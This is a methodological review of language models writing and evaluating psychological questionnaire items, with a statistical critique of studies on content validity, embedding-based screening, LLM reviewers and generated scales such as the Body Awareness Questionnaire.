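Lawshe's content validity ratio is 0.6 whether four experts out of five or eight out of ten call an item essential, but four out of five is much weaker evidence. Suppose the experts have no opinion and each calls an item essential with a probability of one half. At least four out of five will then do so for 19% of items, and at least eight out of ten for 5.5%. Lawshe therefore published minimum values that depend on the size of the panel. The size of the item pool also matters. Ten such experts would pass about eleven out of 200 worthless items at a threshold of 0.6, and language models make pools of that size easy to produce.

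Many researchers instead use the content validity index, the share of experts who rate an item 3 or 4 on a four-point relevance scale. *Assessing the psychological factors associated with vaccine hesitancy* used it with five experts, whose ratings led the researchers to drop an item on narcissistic traits. The index is more lenient than Lawshe's ratio, since an item can be relevant without being essential.

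A common minimum for the index is 0.78 per item, with an average of 0.9 for the whole scale. In *Validating the Doctoral and Academic Writing in Nursing, Midwifery and Allied Health*, fifteen experts gave a questionnaire an average of 0.8, below that minimum. The average reached 0.9 when the researchers counted only the items that had passed. Leaving out the lowest values raises any average, so the second figure is weak evidence that the questionnaire had improved. The same experts rated an item on publication history at 0.93 for relevance but called it vague in their comments, so relying on the index alone would have left the item unchanged.

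### What reaches the reviewers

No panel can read tens of thousands of items. Brooks examined how the choices made before review determine which ones it gets to read.

The experiment combined each of the two prompts described earlier with a set of rules for rejecting items, making two "generation packages". The first package gave the names of the trait and its facets and allowed them in the items. The second gave definitions and behavioural indicators, and banned the names. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 3 27B each ran both packages 20 times for each of the five traits, for a total of 400 runs. Each run ended with 80 items (20 per facet), for a total of 32,000 items.

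Brooks compared the packages by measuring how much closer each item was to its intended target than to the closest other target. Items from the first package were closer to the trait and facet names and to the trait definitions. Items from the second were closer to the behavioural indicators, by 0.22 standard deviations with the largest embedding model.

Part of this difference is circular, because the second prompt supplied the indicators used for scoring, just as the first supplied the names. Brooks also made a comparison without this problem, checking whether items for the same facet resembled one another more than they resembled items for other facets. The second package did better in all ten combinations of writing model and embedding model, but only by 0.008 to 0.032 on a similarity scale that runs from −1 to 1.

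Even this gain can't be attributed to the prompt, because in the second package a program also rejected every item that contained a banned word. If "organized" is missing from the final pool, the model may have followed the instruction or the program may have removed the items that broke it. The rejections also changed the later prompts, which listed only the earlier items that had passed the rules. The model therefore had no warning against repeating the idea of a rejected item. Running both prompts with and without the filter would separate the two effects. Brooks didn't do this and presents the results as a comparison of whole packages.

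Brooks then screened the pools with five embedding models and two network methods, TMFG and EBICglasso, to remove redundant and unstable items as AI-GENIE does. The highest-scoring remaining items went into forms of the kind that experts would review, each with 40 items (two for each of the 20 facets) and 40 reserves. Items were again scored by their closeness to the definitions and indicators, so the text used to rank the second package's items had already been in its prompt.

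Every form that Brooks could complete had all its places filled, but the items in them varied greatly:

| What changed between two forms | Items in common (median, out of 40) |
|---|---|
| Whether an item had to survive both network methods or only one | 29 |
| The embedding model | 6 |

An overlap of six items out of 40 is well above chance. About 400 candidates competed for two places in each facet, so two random selections would have shared fewer than one of the 40 items. The embedding models agreed fairly well on the overall ranking, but on average they shared only one of their top four items in a facet. When many items are almost equally good, small differences decide which rank first, so the forms may differ in wording without differing in quality. Neither experts nor respondents saw any of the forms, so it is not known whether their quality differs. Each form drew on the 8,000 items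 that one model had written with one package. Expert approval of such a form would cover only 40 of those items and provide little evidence about the other 7,960.

The loss of whole facets is more serious. It didn't show in the forms because each drew on 20 runs per trait, so items from one run could fill a gap in another. A researcher who runs a prompt once can't fill gaps this way. With the embedding model BGE-M3 and TMFG, screening cut the average run from 80 items to 38, and the match between clusters and intended facets rose from 0.58 to 0.87 on a version of NMI that corrects for chance. But this combination left 119 facets with no items.

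Both can happen because the final score is based only on the surviving items. If no "prudent" items survive and the "organised" ones split into two clusters, the program still finds the expected four clusters. With another embedding model, 311 of 400 runs ended with four clusters. Only 106 of these matched the facets perfectly, and six had lost a facet completely.

If the final list has no items on prudence, reviewers who see only that list can't tell whether the model never wrote any or the software deleted them. The first problem requires changing the prompt, and the second requires changing the screening. Brooks recommends giving reviewers the history of each item, along with good candidates that were narrowly rejected. At the least, reviewers should see how many items each facet had before and after screening.

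### Experts compared with embeddings

Some researchers would let software judge relevance too. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025), in *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, tested this on two established Big Five questionnaires. One describes behaviour, and the other uses short descriptions such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The experts were ten psychology graduate students in Naples, who rated how necessary each item was for each of the five traits. The researchers assigned each item to the trait with the most positive ratings.

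For the embedding models, a program instead calculated each item's average similarity to the other items of each trait and assigned the item to the trait with the highest average. The table shows how often each method chose the trait intended by the questionnaire.

| Method | Behavioural items | Short descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 84% | 72% |
| General model, Italian items | 64% | 77.5% |
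| General model, English translations | 70% | 80% |
| SurveyBot3000 | 64% | 75% |
| Wulff and Mata's personality model | 72% | 97.5% |
| Milano and colleagues' own model | 80% | 82.5% |

Milano and colleagues conclude that people are better at interpreting behaviour and models are better at recognising related words. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison was uneven. The program had the correct trait for every item except the one it was classifying, whereas the students had to rely on their own idea of each trait. Someone writing items for a new construct would not have a set of correctly labelled items to give the program.

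SurveyBot3000's poor result may also come from the procedure. The model was trained to give opposites a negative similarity, so an item like "I am quiet in company" will count as unlike most other extraversion items. Averaging the similarities then pushes the item towards another trait. Wulff and Mata trained their model to ignore the direction of a correlation, which suits this procedure much better.

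The students misplaced half of the behavioural extraversion items and half of the short neuroticism items, although both questionnaires have been in use for decades. Either those items are ambiguous or graduate students aren't expert enough, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which. A panel that rejects a generated item may also be wrong. Mixing a few established items into the review without telling the panel would help, since a panel that rejects many of those probably isn't a good judge of the new ones.

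### Language models as reviewers

Besides judging relevance, survey researchers use checklists to look for faults in wording. In one of the best known, the Question Appraisal System (QAS-99), a reviewer makes 27 yes-or-no decisions about each question, covering problems such as vague terms, difficult recall, sensitive topics and missing answer options.

Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 apply the QAS-99 checklist to 118 draft questions in *Survey question evaluation at scale*, part of the British research programme Survey Futures. Graduate students on a questionnaire design course had written the questions and already assessed them with the same checklist. One of the researchers, who has over 20 years' experience, then assessed them too. GPT-4 found an average of 3.5 problems per question, the students 6.3 and the expert 12.1.

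Roberts and colleagues report agreement both as a percentage and as Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance. If A is the observed agreement and π is the average share of decisions that the two reviewers flag as problems, then:

AC1 = (A − C) / (1 − C), where C = 2π(1 − π)

GPT-4 flagged 13% of decisions and the students flagged 24%. The average is 18%, so the agreement expected by chance (C) is 0.30. With an observed agreement of 0.735, AC1 is 0.62.

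| Pair | Agreement | AC1 | Agreement if each had flagged at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and students | 74% | 0.62 | 69% |
| GPT-4 and expert | 63% | 0.36 | 54% |
| Students and expert | 64% | 0.38 | 53% |

The last column is calculated from the share of decisions that each reviewer flagged. It is only a rough guide because it treats all 27 decisions alike. By this measure, agreement between GPT-4 and the students was only about four points higher than chance, compared with nine points for GPT-4 and the expert. GPT-4 appears closest to the students, but two reviewers who seldom flag anything will agree most of the time whatever they review. Roberts and colleagues prefer AC1 because other corrections become unstable when problems are rare, but AC1 gives a lot of credit for decisions that neither reviewer flagged.

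GPT-4 flagged only 22% of the problems the expert had flagged, while the students flagged 37%. Of the problems likely to bias answers, such as sensitive wording or an implied "right" answer, GPT-4 flagged 24% and the students 51%. It also missed many double-barrelled questions, which are a basic fault. However, the expert had also flagged about three-quarters of the problems that GPT-4 did flag.

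Disagreements clustered around unclear wording and answer options. Vague and missing categories accounted for more than half of the disagreements between GPT-4 and the expert about answer options. The students and the expert often disagreed about these categories too, so part of the trouble is that the checklist doesn't define how vague a category has to be to count as a problem.

The expert's own list isn't a perfect standard either. Two more experts assessed 30 of the questions, and the three averaged 11.3, 10.6 and 7.3 problems per question. They agreed on 72% of decisions. A reviewer who flags many problems may be perceptive or merely strict, and Roberts and colleagues note earlier criticism that the QAS encourages false alarms. They also describe a study by Metheney and Yehle in which the models were stricter than the human expert. The models flagged problems that the expert hadn't in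 about 15% of cases, and missed problems that the expert had found in about 5%.

On the same 30 questions, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 62% of the problems likely to bias answers, compared with 21% for GPT-4 and 67% on average for the other experts. It also raised more problems that the first expert hadn't raised. GPT-4's results are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, although 30 questions are too few to establish how good the newer models are.

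Models look more capable when they are tested on faults deliberately added to questions than on problems listed by experts. In *LLMs for survey pretesting*, the best set-up asked the model to work through each question as a respondent would. It found 75% of the known problems in 20 flawed questions, with few false alarms. This rate isn't comparable with the share of expert-listed problems that models find, because deliberate faults are usually obvious once pointed out, while many of the problems experts list are debatable.

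Other researchers use models to enlarge the panel. The FALCON-AI researchers had only four experts, while many studies have five, so they gave a model the same review document and used its scores and comments as a supplement. *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models* replaces the panel with models playing roles such as a children's surgeon, a qualitative researcher and a relative of an emergency patient. It counts each pairing of a role with a model as one expert.

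Counting them this way is hard to justify. A panel's unanimity is informative because its members could have disagreed, but five roles played by one model will tend to share its misreadings. Adding a second model may not help much. In the study by Roberts and colleagues, the decisions of GPT-4 and Claude matched each other 83% of the time but matched the experts' decisions only 69% of the time. If the reviewing model also wrote the items, it is even less likely to flag problems in them. A model's comments can still be useful, because a person can read each one and decide whether it is right.

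Ordinary people can review items too. In 2025, researchers built a workflow in which language models write questionnaires, pretest them and adapt existing ones for another country, where specialists and pilot participants may be hard to find. They asked 238 people in the United States and 118 in South Africa to rate the results. Participants found the generated text clearer and the pretested text more specific, and rated the adapted questions slightly clearer and less biased than the traditional ones.

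These raters resemble future respondents more than a panel of professors does, so they are good judges of tone and local fit. But they can find a question clear without understanding it as the researcher intended. The Spanish and Dutch respondents who rated the importance of "family" presumably found the word clear, but the two groups had different people in mind. Such ratings also don't show whether the questions cover the construct.

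### Dividing the work between prompt and review

A prompt can prevent only the faults that its author foresees and can put into words. Rules about the response format, the perspective and the quota for each facet belong in the prompt, because they apply to every item and take no effort to repeat. Leaving reviewers to catch faults that these rules could prevent wastes their time. The expert assessments in the QAS-99 study took about 15 minutes per question, so a pool of 60 items would take one expert 15 hours.

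Reviewers read the items the model wrote, so they can notice when an item with a correct label measures something else or nearly copies a published one. They can also recognise an omission that nobody thought of when writing the prompt, such as fairness between neighbourhoods in the trust example. Reviewers also need to check whether items follow the prompt's rules about wording. Even after generation and screening, a program flagged the wording of about 16 of the 40 items in Brooks's forms. Some of these will have been false alarms, since the program also flagged ordinary negation, but only a reader can tell which.

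When reviewers find a problem that is likely to recur, researchers should revise the prompt to address it. For example, if three items assume that the respondent has complained to the council, researchers should add to the prompt that many residents haven't. A single clumsy item is quicker to rewrite by hand.

Expert review works badly when the same person writes the prompt and reviews the items. An expert who counts all criticism of the council as distrust will approve items based on the same assumption. At least some reviewers should not have seen the prompt. They could list what they think the construct includes before they read any items, and the researcher could then compare their lists with the facets in the prompt. But experts from one field often share a theory, and then a second expert will overlook the same things as the first.

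Even a good panel can't foresee how people will answer. Two judges had approved the items that GPT-2 wrote for conscientiousness, but those items turned out to be only loosely related. Analysing the text of items also predicts answers only partly. *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development* (Milano, Pizzo and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 between the similarity in meaning of 58 items on students' distress and the pattern in students' answers. The best structure derived from the text had a fit index (CFI) of 0.88 on those answers, below the 0.95 that counts as good.

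Simulated answers can mislead reviewers about how to revise a scale. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared human and simulated answers to questions about computer skills. People chose the lowest of four answer categories 21.5% of the time, and the language model 0.18% of the time. Both sets of answers gave much the same results on which items fitted the scale. But a developer with only the simulated answers would have merged the two lowest categories and written harder items. The human answers supported keeping all four categories and showed that easier items were needed as well, because 14% of people had given the lowest answer to every question.

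## Testing a detailed and a general prompt on respondents

The claim about expert prompts comes from a study that did collect answers from people. Angelelli and colleagues had ChatGPT write two versions of an established questionnaire, one from a detailed prompt and one from a general prompt, and compared both with the original. They went beyond alpha by examining how each item works for people at different levels of the trait. This can reveal differences that alpha doesn't, but the groups were small and each prompt produced only one questionnaire, so the study can't show that the prompts caused any differences.

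### Three versions of one questionnaire

The Body Awareness Questionnaire measures how closely people notice normal bodily processes that aren't mainly emotional. One of its items is "I know in advance when I'm getting the flu". The questionnaire's developers started with 52 items and kept 18, according to *Body Awareness*, a review of such questionnaires. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("Not at all true for me") to 7 ("Very true for me"), and researchers usually combine the ratings into a single score.

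Angelelli and colleagues drafted several prompts and kept the most specific and the least specific. The detailed prompt included example questions based on ones in the literature. With it, ChatGPT produced 18 items that matched the original items one for one, in the same order, so this version was in effect a paraphrase. The general prompt asked for a psychological test of attention to bodily reactions not influenced by emotional state, with 18 items and a seven-point scale. Its items had no strict counterparts in the original. The paper includes neither the prompts nor the generated items, so readers can't judge how far either version differed from the original wording.

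The researchers randomly assigned each of 178 people to one version. Of these, 56 received the original, 57 the detailed version and 65 the general version.

### Reliability

Alpha was 0.839 for the original, 0.775 for the detailed version and 0.815 for the general one. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Angelelli and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not differ in reliability as measured by alpha. That conclusion is too strong for groups this small. By the same test, the detailed version's alpha would have had to be about 0.73 or lower to be significantly below the original's. The 95% interval for the general version runs from 0.685 to 0.876, which includes both mediocre and very good values.

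The ranking also depends on which reliability coefficient is used. On a form of alpha designed for ordered categories, the general version had the highest value (0.864) and the detailed version the lowest (0.825).

An alpha of 0.775 is normal for this questionnaire. *Exploring body consciousness of dancers, athletes, and lightly physically active adults* reports earlier results of 0.77 to 0.83 for the human-written version. A scale with eighteen items can also reach such values when its items correlate weakly. The three alphas correspond to average correlations between items of about 0.22, 0.16 and 0.20.

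### Does the general version have a second factor?

Angelelli and colleagues found one factor each in the answers to the original and detailed versions, but two in the answers to the general version. They take this as evidence that the structure of a generated test depends on the prompt.

To count factors, software computes eigenvalues from the correlations between items. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one dimension accounts for, in units of a single item's variance, so the eigenvalues of 18 items add up to 18. Even unrelated items produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance, especially in small samples. The researcher therefore compares each eigenvalue with a cutoff, starting with the largest, and counts those that come before the first to fall short.

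The general version narrowly met the criterion for two factors. Its second eigenvalue was 2.198, just above its cutoff of 2.147, while the original's was 2.179, just below its cutoff of 2.245. The two eigenvalues are nearly the same, and the cutoffs differ because more people answered the general version. If the cutoffs were exchanged, the original would have two factors and the general version would have one.

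There is also a problem with the cutoffs themselves. Angelelli and colleagues used a rule that Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, defined for J items and n respondents as:

cutoffⱼ = (1 + √(J/n))² × (J − l₁ − … − lⱼ₋₁) / (J − j + 1), or 1 if that is larger

Here l₁ to lⱼ₋₁ are the observed eigenvalues before the jth. A large first dimension leaves less variance for the others, so the later cutoffs are lower. But the software package that Angelelli and colleagues used subtracts the earlier cutoffs instead of the observed eigenvalues (see *R/EMPKC.R* in its code). For the general version, the first cutoff is 2.329, and 2.329 × (18 − 2.329) / 17 gives the published second cutoff of 2.147. With the observed first eigenvalue, 5.841, the second cutoff is 2.329 × (18 − 5.841) / 17, or 1.67.

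The table applies the 2017 formula to the published eigenvalues.

| | Original | Detailed prompt | General prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second eigenvalue (cutoff) | 2.18 (1.81) | 1.95 (1.83) | 2.20 (1.67) |
| Third eigenvalue (cutoff) | 1.64 (1.59) | 1.70 (1.65) | 1.63 (1.45) |
| Fourth eigenvalue (cutoff) | 1.40 (1.43) | 1.43 (1.48) | 1.25 (1.29) |
| Factors by the 2017 formula | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Factors reported in the study | 1 | 1 | 2 |

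With the corrected cutoffs, all three versions have three factors, and the difference between the prompts disappears. The count of three isn't reliable either, because in two versions the third eigenvalue exceeds its cutoff by only about 0.05.

Other researchers have run into the same discrepancy. According to *EKC* (2025), the documentation for the Rnest package, van Assen himself reported the confusion in June 2025, and it affected several packages. The variant did fairly well in simulations, but according to *EKC*, the documentation for the EFAtools package, the two rules often suggest quite different numbers of factors.

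Angelelli and colleagues also checked whether a single dimension dominates the answers, by testing whether items are still related among people with the same overall score. All three versions passed when the scores came from a statistical model of the answers. When each person's median answer was the score, the detailed version clearly failed one of the three criteria, and the general version narrowly failed the same one. The detailed version therefore did worse than the general one on this check, although the general version was the one that stood out in the factor count.

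A second factor wouldn't be unique to items from a general prompt, because human-written items can also produce one. Sánchez-Sánchez, Klysing and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Spanish Version of the Body Awareness Questionnaire (BAQ)*, gave a translation of the human-written items to 281 people and found that two factors fitted best, one about energy levels and one about predicting the body's responses. They report that this agrees with the Swedish and German versions. Carre, Shankland and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the French version of the Body Awareness Questionnaire*, found that one factor and four factors both fitted acceptably. If human translations of the same items differ this much, a change from one factor to two is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

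### How the graded response model describes an item

For the rest of their analysis, Angelelli and colleagues used the graded response model, which predicts how likely a person is to choose each answer to an item. The person has a level of the trait, θ, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The probability of answering h or lower on item j is:

Pₕ = 1 / (1 + exp[γⱼ · (θ − βⱼ − δₕ)])

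The difficulty, βⱼ, is how much of the trait a person needs before they tend to agree with the item. The thresholds, δ₁ to δ₆, mark the steps between the seven answers, and in this study all 18 items in a version share them. The discrimination, γⱼ, is how sharply the answers change as the trait increases.

Items 5 and 15 of the original have almost the same difficulty (−0.89), but item 5 has a discrimination of 1.38 and item 15 of only 0.70. With the published estimates, the model gives these probabilities of an answer of 5 or higher:

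| Person's level of body awareness | Item 5 | Item 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 22% | 35% |
| Average | 53% | 51% |
| One standard deviation above average | 82% | 68% |

People with average body awareness answer the two items alike, but item 5 separates people with low and high awareness much better. Alpha can't show this difference because it gives one figure for the whole scale.

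### Did paraphrasing reorder the items?

If ChatGPT's paraphrases kept the meaning of the original items, the hardest items in the original should also be the hardest in the detailed version. Angelelli and colleagues found that the items rank differently in the two versions, on both difficulty and discrimination. They conclude that the items function differently even though the two questionnaires appear to match.

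The paper's test requires identical orders, which 18 estimates from about 57 people per group would almost never produce. A rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is more informative. The correlation calculated from the published orders is 0.56 for difficulty and 0.50 for discrimination.

The study has no baseline for judging how low those values are, because it didn't have two groups answer the original. For discrimination, the published uncertainties allow a rough estimate. The typical standard deviation of an estimate is about 0.16, nearly as large as the spread between the original's items (0.19). With that much noise, the items' rank orders from two groups of this size would probably correlate at only about 0.6, even if the items were identical. A correlation of 0.50 is therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing changed anything.

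Two items account for most of the disagreement in difficulty. Item 1 was the easiest in the original and the eleventh easiest in the detailed version, while item 2 went from fifth easiest to hardest. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.84. ChatGPT may have changed the meaning of only those two items, but checking that would require the items' wording.

Carre and colleagues published the average rating of every item in the French translation, from 610 people, which allows an outside comparison. Assuming that the items have the same numbers, their order of difficulty in France correlates at 0.62 with their order in the study's original version and at 0.74 with their order in ChatGPT's paraphrase. Items 1 and 2 were seventh and fifteenth easiest in France, closer to their places in the paraphrase than in the original. Two versions of the human-written questionnaire can therefore disagree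 about as much as the original and the paraphrase did. The comparison doesn't show that the paraphrase was better, because the languages and populations differ.

### Where on the scale the items are informative

An item can be good at telling apart people with low body awareness but useless among people with high body awareness. The item information function measures this for every level of the trait:

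Iⱼ(θ) = γⱼ² · Σₕ [Pₕ(1 − Pₕ) − Pₕ₋₁(1 − Pₕ₋₁)]² / pₕ

Here pₕ is the probability of answering exactly h, P₀ is 0 and P₇ is 1. Information is high where a small difference in the trait would noticeably change the likely answer. For an average person, item 5 of the original has an information value of 0.60 and item 15 has 0.16, so it would take almost four items like item 15 to provide as much information as item 5.

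The test information function is the sum over all the items:

T(θ) = I₁(θ) + I₂(θ) + … + I₁₈(θ)

The standard error of a person's estimated trait level is approximately one divided by the square root of T. At a trait level where T is 4, the standard error is 0.5, or half a standard deviation of the trait. If T is 9, it falls to 0.33.

The total information over the whole range of the trait was 42.6 for the original, 46.3 for the detailed version and 49.0 for the general one. By this measure, both generated versions did slightly better than the original. Angelelli and colleagues publish no intervals for these totals, so the differences may be due to chance.

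They focus more on how the information is distributed. They rescaled each item's curve so that the area under it was 1, then compared each original item with its paraphrase. For 17 of the 18 pairs, at least 64% of the original item's information lay where its curve was higher than the paraphrase's. The corresponding share for the paraphrases was at most 51%. So the original's information is concentrated in the middle of the scale, while the detailed version's is spread over a wider range.

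The 18 pairs aren't independent, so the same result in 17 of them is weaker evidence than 17 independent results would be. All the items in a version share the same six thresholds, and widely spaced thresholds flatten every item's curve. The lowest and highest thresholds are 4.98 apart in the original and 6.33 apart in the detailed version, so most of the 17 results probably reflect this one difference. Having a few more people in one group who avoid extreme answers could produce it. Item 15 is the exception because its paraphrase has a much higher discrimination than the original (1.00 against 0.70), which narrows its curve.

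Angelelli and colleagues see the wider spread as an example of the uncertainty in what artificial systems produce, and suggest that it may affect validity. But a wide spread can also be an advantage, because a survey of the general population also needs to measure people with unusually high or low body awareness, and items that are informative only near the average measure them poorly.

They also interpret the difficulties and thresholds separately. In their view, the general prompt produced easier items, but its vagueness may have made the high answers harder to reach. The model can't support this distinction well, because adding 1 to every difficulty and subtracting 1 from every threshold leaves all the predicted answers unchanged. The data determine only the sum of the two.

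That sum shows a difference the paper doesn't discuss. With the published estimates, an average person has a 56% chance of answering 5 or higher on a typical item in the original, 72% in the detailed version and 77% in the general one. In the French sample, about 52% of the answers to the human-written items were 5 or higher. The original and the detailed version differ by about 0.8 on the trait scale, whereas random assignment would typically make groups of this size differ by about 0.2. People apparently found ChatGPT's items easier to agree with, and the level of detail in the prompt made little difference. This is probably the clearest result in the data. Someone who replaced the original with a generated version halfway through a project would therefore see body awareness appear to rise.

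### Earlier evidence on paraphrased items

In *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent*, Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2024) used language models to reword an eight-item depression questionnaire, because people who answer the same questionnaire every day get bored and start to drop out. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-3 each original item with its response scale and asked for a paraphrase. The models wrote 178 variants, which a psychologist's review reduced to 67.

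An animated character then asked 105 people the questions once a day for two weeks. A third heard the standard questions. The others heard variants that the program picked at random, and half of this second group also heard jokes and small talk. Alpha was 0.76 for the standard questions and 0.65 for the variants. Yun and colleagues call 0.65 acceptable, although many researchers would not.

Some variants differ in meaning from the original items despite the psychologist's review. For "I felt depressed", one variant asks about changes in sleep patterns, which can have many other causes. For "I felt helpless", another asks about being unable to control a situation. The original items refer to the past seven days, but some variants refer to the past day or to no period.

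Selecting the variants at random probably lowered alpha as well. On a given day, one person might hear a mild variant of an item and another a severe one, so their answers would differ even if they were equally depressed. The alpha of 0.65 was therefore calculated from a changing mixture of questions, and a fixed set of eight variants might have had a higher alpha.

The variants still measured depression fairly well. In all three groups, scores correlated at 0.80 or more with an established depression questionnaire that people completed at the end. With 35 people per group, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 0.90, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of validity.

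The body awareness study also found a lower alpha for the paraphrase than for the original, by 0.06 compared with 0.11 here. Both studies are small, but their similar results make it plausible that paraphrasing by a model reduces consistency somewhat. They don't show whether a better prompt would prevent the loss, because Yun and colleagues tested only one prompt.

### A design that would isolate the prompt

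Angelelli and colleagues call their study preliminary and say that comparing the order of items properly would require the same people to answer more than one version. This design would help, but it wouldn't be enough to show the prompt's effect.

The two prompts differed in more than detail, because one led to a paraphrase of existing items and the other asked for new ones. A researcher measuring a new construct has nothing to paraphrase, so it would be more useful to compare prompts that all ask for new items. The first of these could name only the construct, the second could add a definition and facets, and the third could also add an expert's knowledge of the construct's boundaries and the population. Paraphrasing could be a separate condition.

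Each level also needs several prompts written by different people. Angelelli and colleagues used one prompt per level, so any effect they found could come from the particular wording of a single prompt. A test of expertise could have domain experts and non-experts write prompts of about the same length, with the same fields to fill in.

The researchers should then run each prompt several times, because the same prompt produces different items each time. They should either leave every questionnaire unedited or edit all of them by the same rules, decided in advance.

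Some invented figures show how much this repetition matters. Suppose that alpha varies with a standard deviation of 0.03 between prompts at the same level, 0.04 between runs of the same prompt, and 0.03 between samples of respondents. With P prompts per level, R runs per prompt and a separate sample for each questionnaire, the difference between two levels has a standard error of:

√(2 × [0.03²/P + 0.04²/(P·R) + 0.03²/(P·R)])

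With one prompt and one run, the standard error is 0.08. Chance alone could then easily produce the 0.04 difference between the detailed and general versions of the Body Awareness Questionnaire. Using four prompts with three runs each lowers the standard error to 0.03. Recruiting more people for a single pair of questionnaires would reduce only the last term, which comes from sampling respondents.

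Having the same people answer several versions removes another source of noise, because differences between versions can't then come from differences between groups. Paul's respondents answered all three versions of each scale, so the study could show that their scores hardly depended on the prompt. But people who answer eighteen questions about their bodies and then eighteen similar ones may remember their first answers or lose interest. It's better to randomise the order of the versions and leave a few weeks between sessions.

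The most important comparison missing from Angelelli and colleagues' study is a second administration of the original questionnaire. In the French study, 77 people took the questionnaire again after three weeks, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.81. A generated version that correlated with the original at 0.78 over the same interval would be almost as close to the original as the original is to itself, but without the repeat, 0.78 could look like a substantial loss. The repeat would also show how much the order of the items and the number of factors change when the wording stays the same.

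Such a study is feasible. Three levels with four prompts each and three runs per prompt would produce 36 questionnaires. Each respondent would answer the original and one generated version in the first session, then the original and a different generated version three weeks later. Each session would have 36 items, and 1,800 respondents would provide 100 sets of answers to each generated questionnaire. Because everyone answers the original, the graded response model can place all 36 generated versions on the same scale. A smaller study could drop one of the levels but would still need several prompts per level and several runs per prompt.

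Respondents should also answer questions about something that body awareness ought to predict. Sánchez-Sánchez and colleagues found that people who meditate scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on the Spanish version than people who don't. A similar difference on a generated questionnaire would be some evidence that it measures body awareness, whatever its alpha. Angelelli and colleagues did not ask their respondents any such questions, so their data can show that the three versions give different results but not which one measures body awareness best.

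## Scales generated from short prompts and used without editing

If a one-line request can produce a scale that works about as well as an established one, nobody needs an expert to write the prompt. Researchers at a university in the American Mountain West tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo two requests that anyone could write and using the resulting scales unedited. The scales did well, but the researchers chose two of the most written-about constructs in psychology, and some of their statistics would have looked good whatever the model wrote.

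### Two one-line requests

The model wrote ten items in response to the first request, "create a scale for measuring self-esteem". The second request was for a 15-item scale of right-wing authoritarianism, an attitude that combines obedience to authority, hostility to outsiders and attachment to convention. Then 140 undergraduates, three-quarters of them women, answered both generated scales, along with Rosenberg's ten-item self-esteem scale and a ten-item version of Altemeyer's authoritarianism scale.

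The generated self-esteem scale was more internally consistent than Rosenberg's, and scores on the two scales correlated strongly. Its items formed a single factor, consistent with the model's output, while Rosenberg's formed two, one for positively worded items and one for negatively worded items.

For authoritarianism, the model proposed subscales for submission to authority, aggression towards outgroups, and conventionalism without being asked for subscales. Earlier research had found the same three in the established scale. The generated subscales for submission and aggression correlated strongly with their established counterparts, but the one for conventionalism correlated only modestly. When the researchers treated each scale as a single dimension, the generated scale was again more consistent than the established one, and total scores on the two correlated highly. The researchers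 conclude that unedited scales may be good enough for research, although they still want experts to review them.

The request for an authoritarianism scale was short, but it used "right-wing authoritarianism", a technical term from one research literature that includes the three facets. Someone without training in that literature might have asked for "questions about people who want a strong leader", and the study can't show what the model would have written in response.

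### What agreement between two scales can show

A high correlation doesn't mean that two measures give the same scores. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high correlates perfectly with an accurate one. The Bland–Altman method is meant to detect such differences. The researcher plots the difference between each person's two scores against the average of the two. The mean difference is the bias. A slope in the plot, called proportional error, means that the gap between the measures changes as scores rise. The limits of agreement lie 1.96 standard deviations of the differences on either side of the bias, and about 95% of people's differences should fall between them.

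The researchers found negligible bias and no proportional error for self-esteem. They also found negligible bias for the full authoritarianism scale, but the limits were wider for its subscales.

Standardisation probably guaranteed most of these results. Rosenberg's scale has four response options and the generated one has five, so the researchers standardised the scores before comparing the means. Standardising normally gives every scale a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so two standardised scales can't differ in their means. If the Bland–Altman analysis used the same scores, the bias and the proportional error both had to be zero. The proportional error depends on the difference between the two variances, which would be equal.

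That leaves the limits of agreement, which for standardised scores depend only on the correlation, r:

limits = ±1.96 × √(2 − 2r)

A correlation of 0.9 gives limits of ±0.88 standard deviations, 0.8 gives ±1.24, and 0.5 gives ±1.96. Even at 0.8, about one person in nine would get two scores more than one standard deviation apart. The wider limits for the subscales therefore follow from their weaker correlations.

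Standardising scores can also hide a real difference. In the study by Angelelli and colleagues, people apparently found it easier to agree with ChatGPT's body awareness items than with the originals. If the undergraduates had rated themselves more highly on the generated self-esteem scale, comparing standardised scores could not have shown it.

### Why the generated scales were so consistent

The generated authoritarianism scale had fifteen items and the established one had ten. Longer scales have higher alphas. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, going from ten items to fifteen raises alpha from 0.81 to 0.87, so the generated scale could have had a higher alpha without having better items.

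The two self-esteem scales were equally long, but half of Rosenberg's items, such as "I certainly feel useless at times", are negatively worded. People who agree with everything, or who misread a negative item, weaken the correlations between the positive and negative items. This can't happen in a scale with only positive items, and models seem to write positive items unless someone asks for others. None of the 108 items that ChatGPT wrote for Paul's dissertation is reverse-worded. If the generated self-esteem items were also mostly positive, the scale's single factor and higher consistency may have come from the wording, and anyone who agrees with every statement would get a high score.

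Repetition is another possible cause, and the researchers did not check for it. *Evaluating Item Content and Scale Characteristics Using a Pretrained Neural Network Model* (2024) found that embeddings of the items' meaning in 386 published scales helped predict the scales' alphas, so alpha depends partly on the text of the items.

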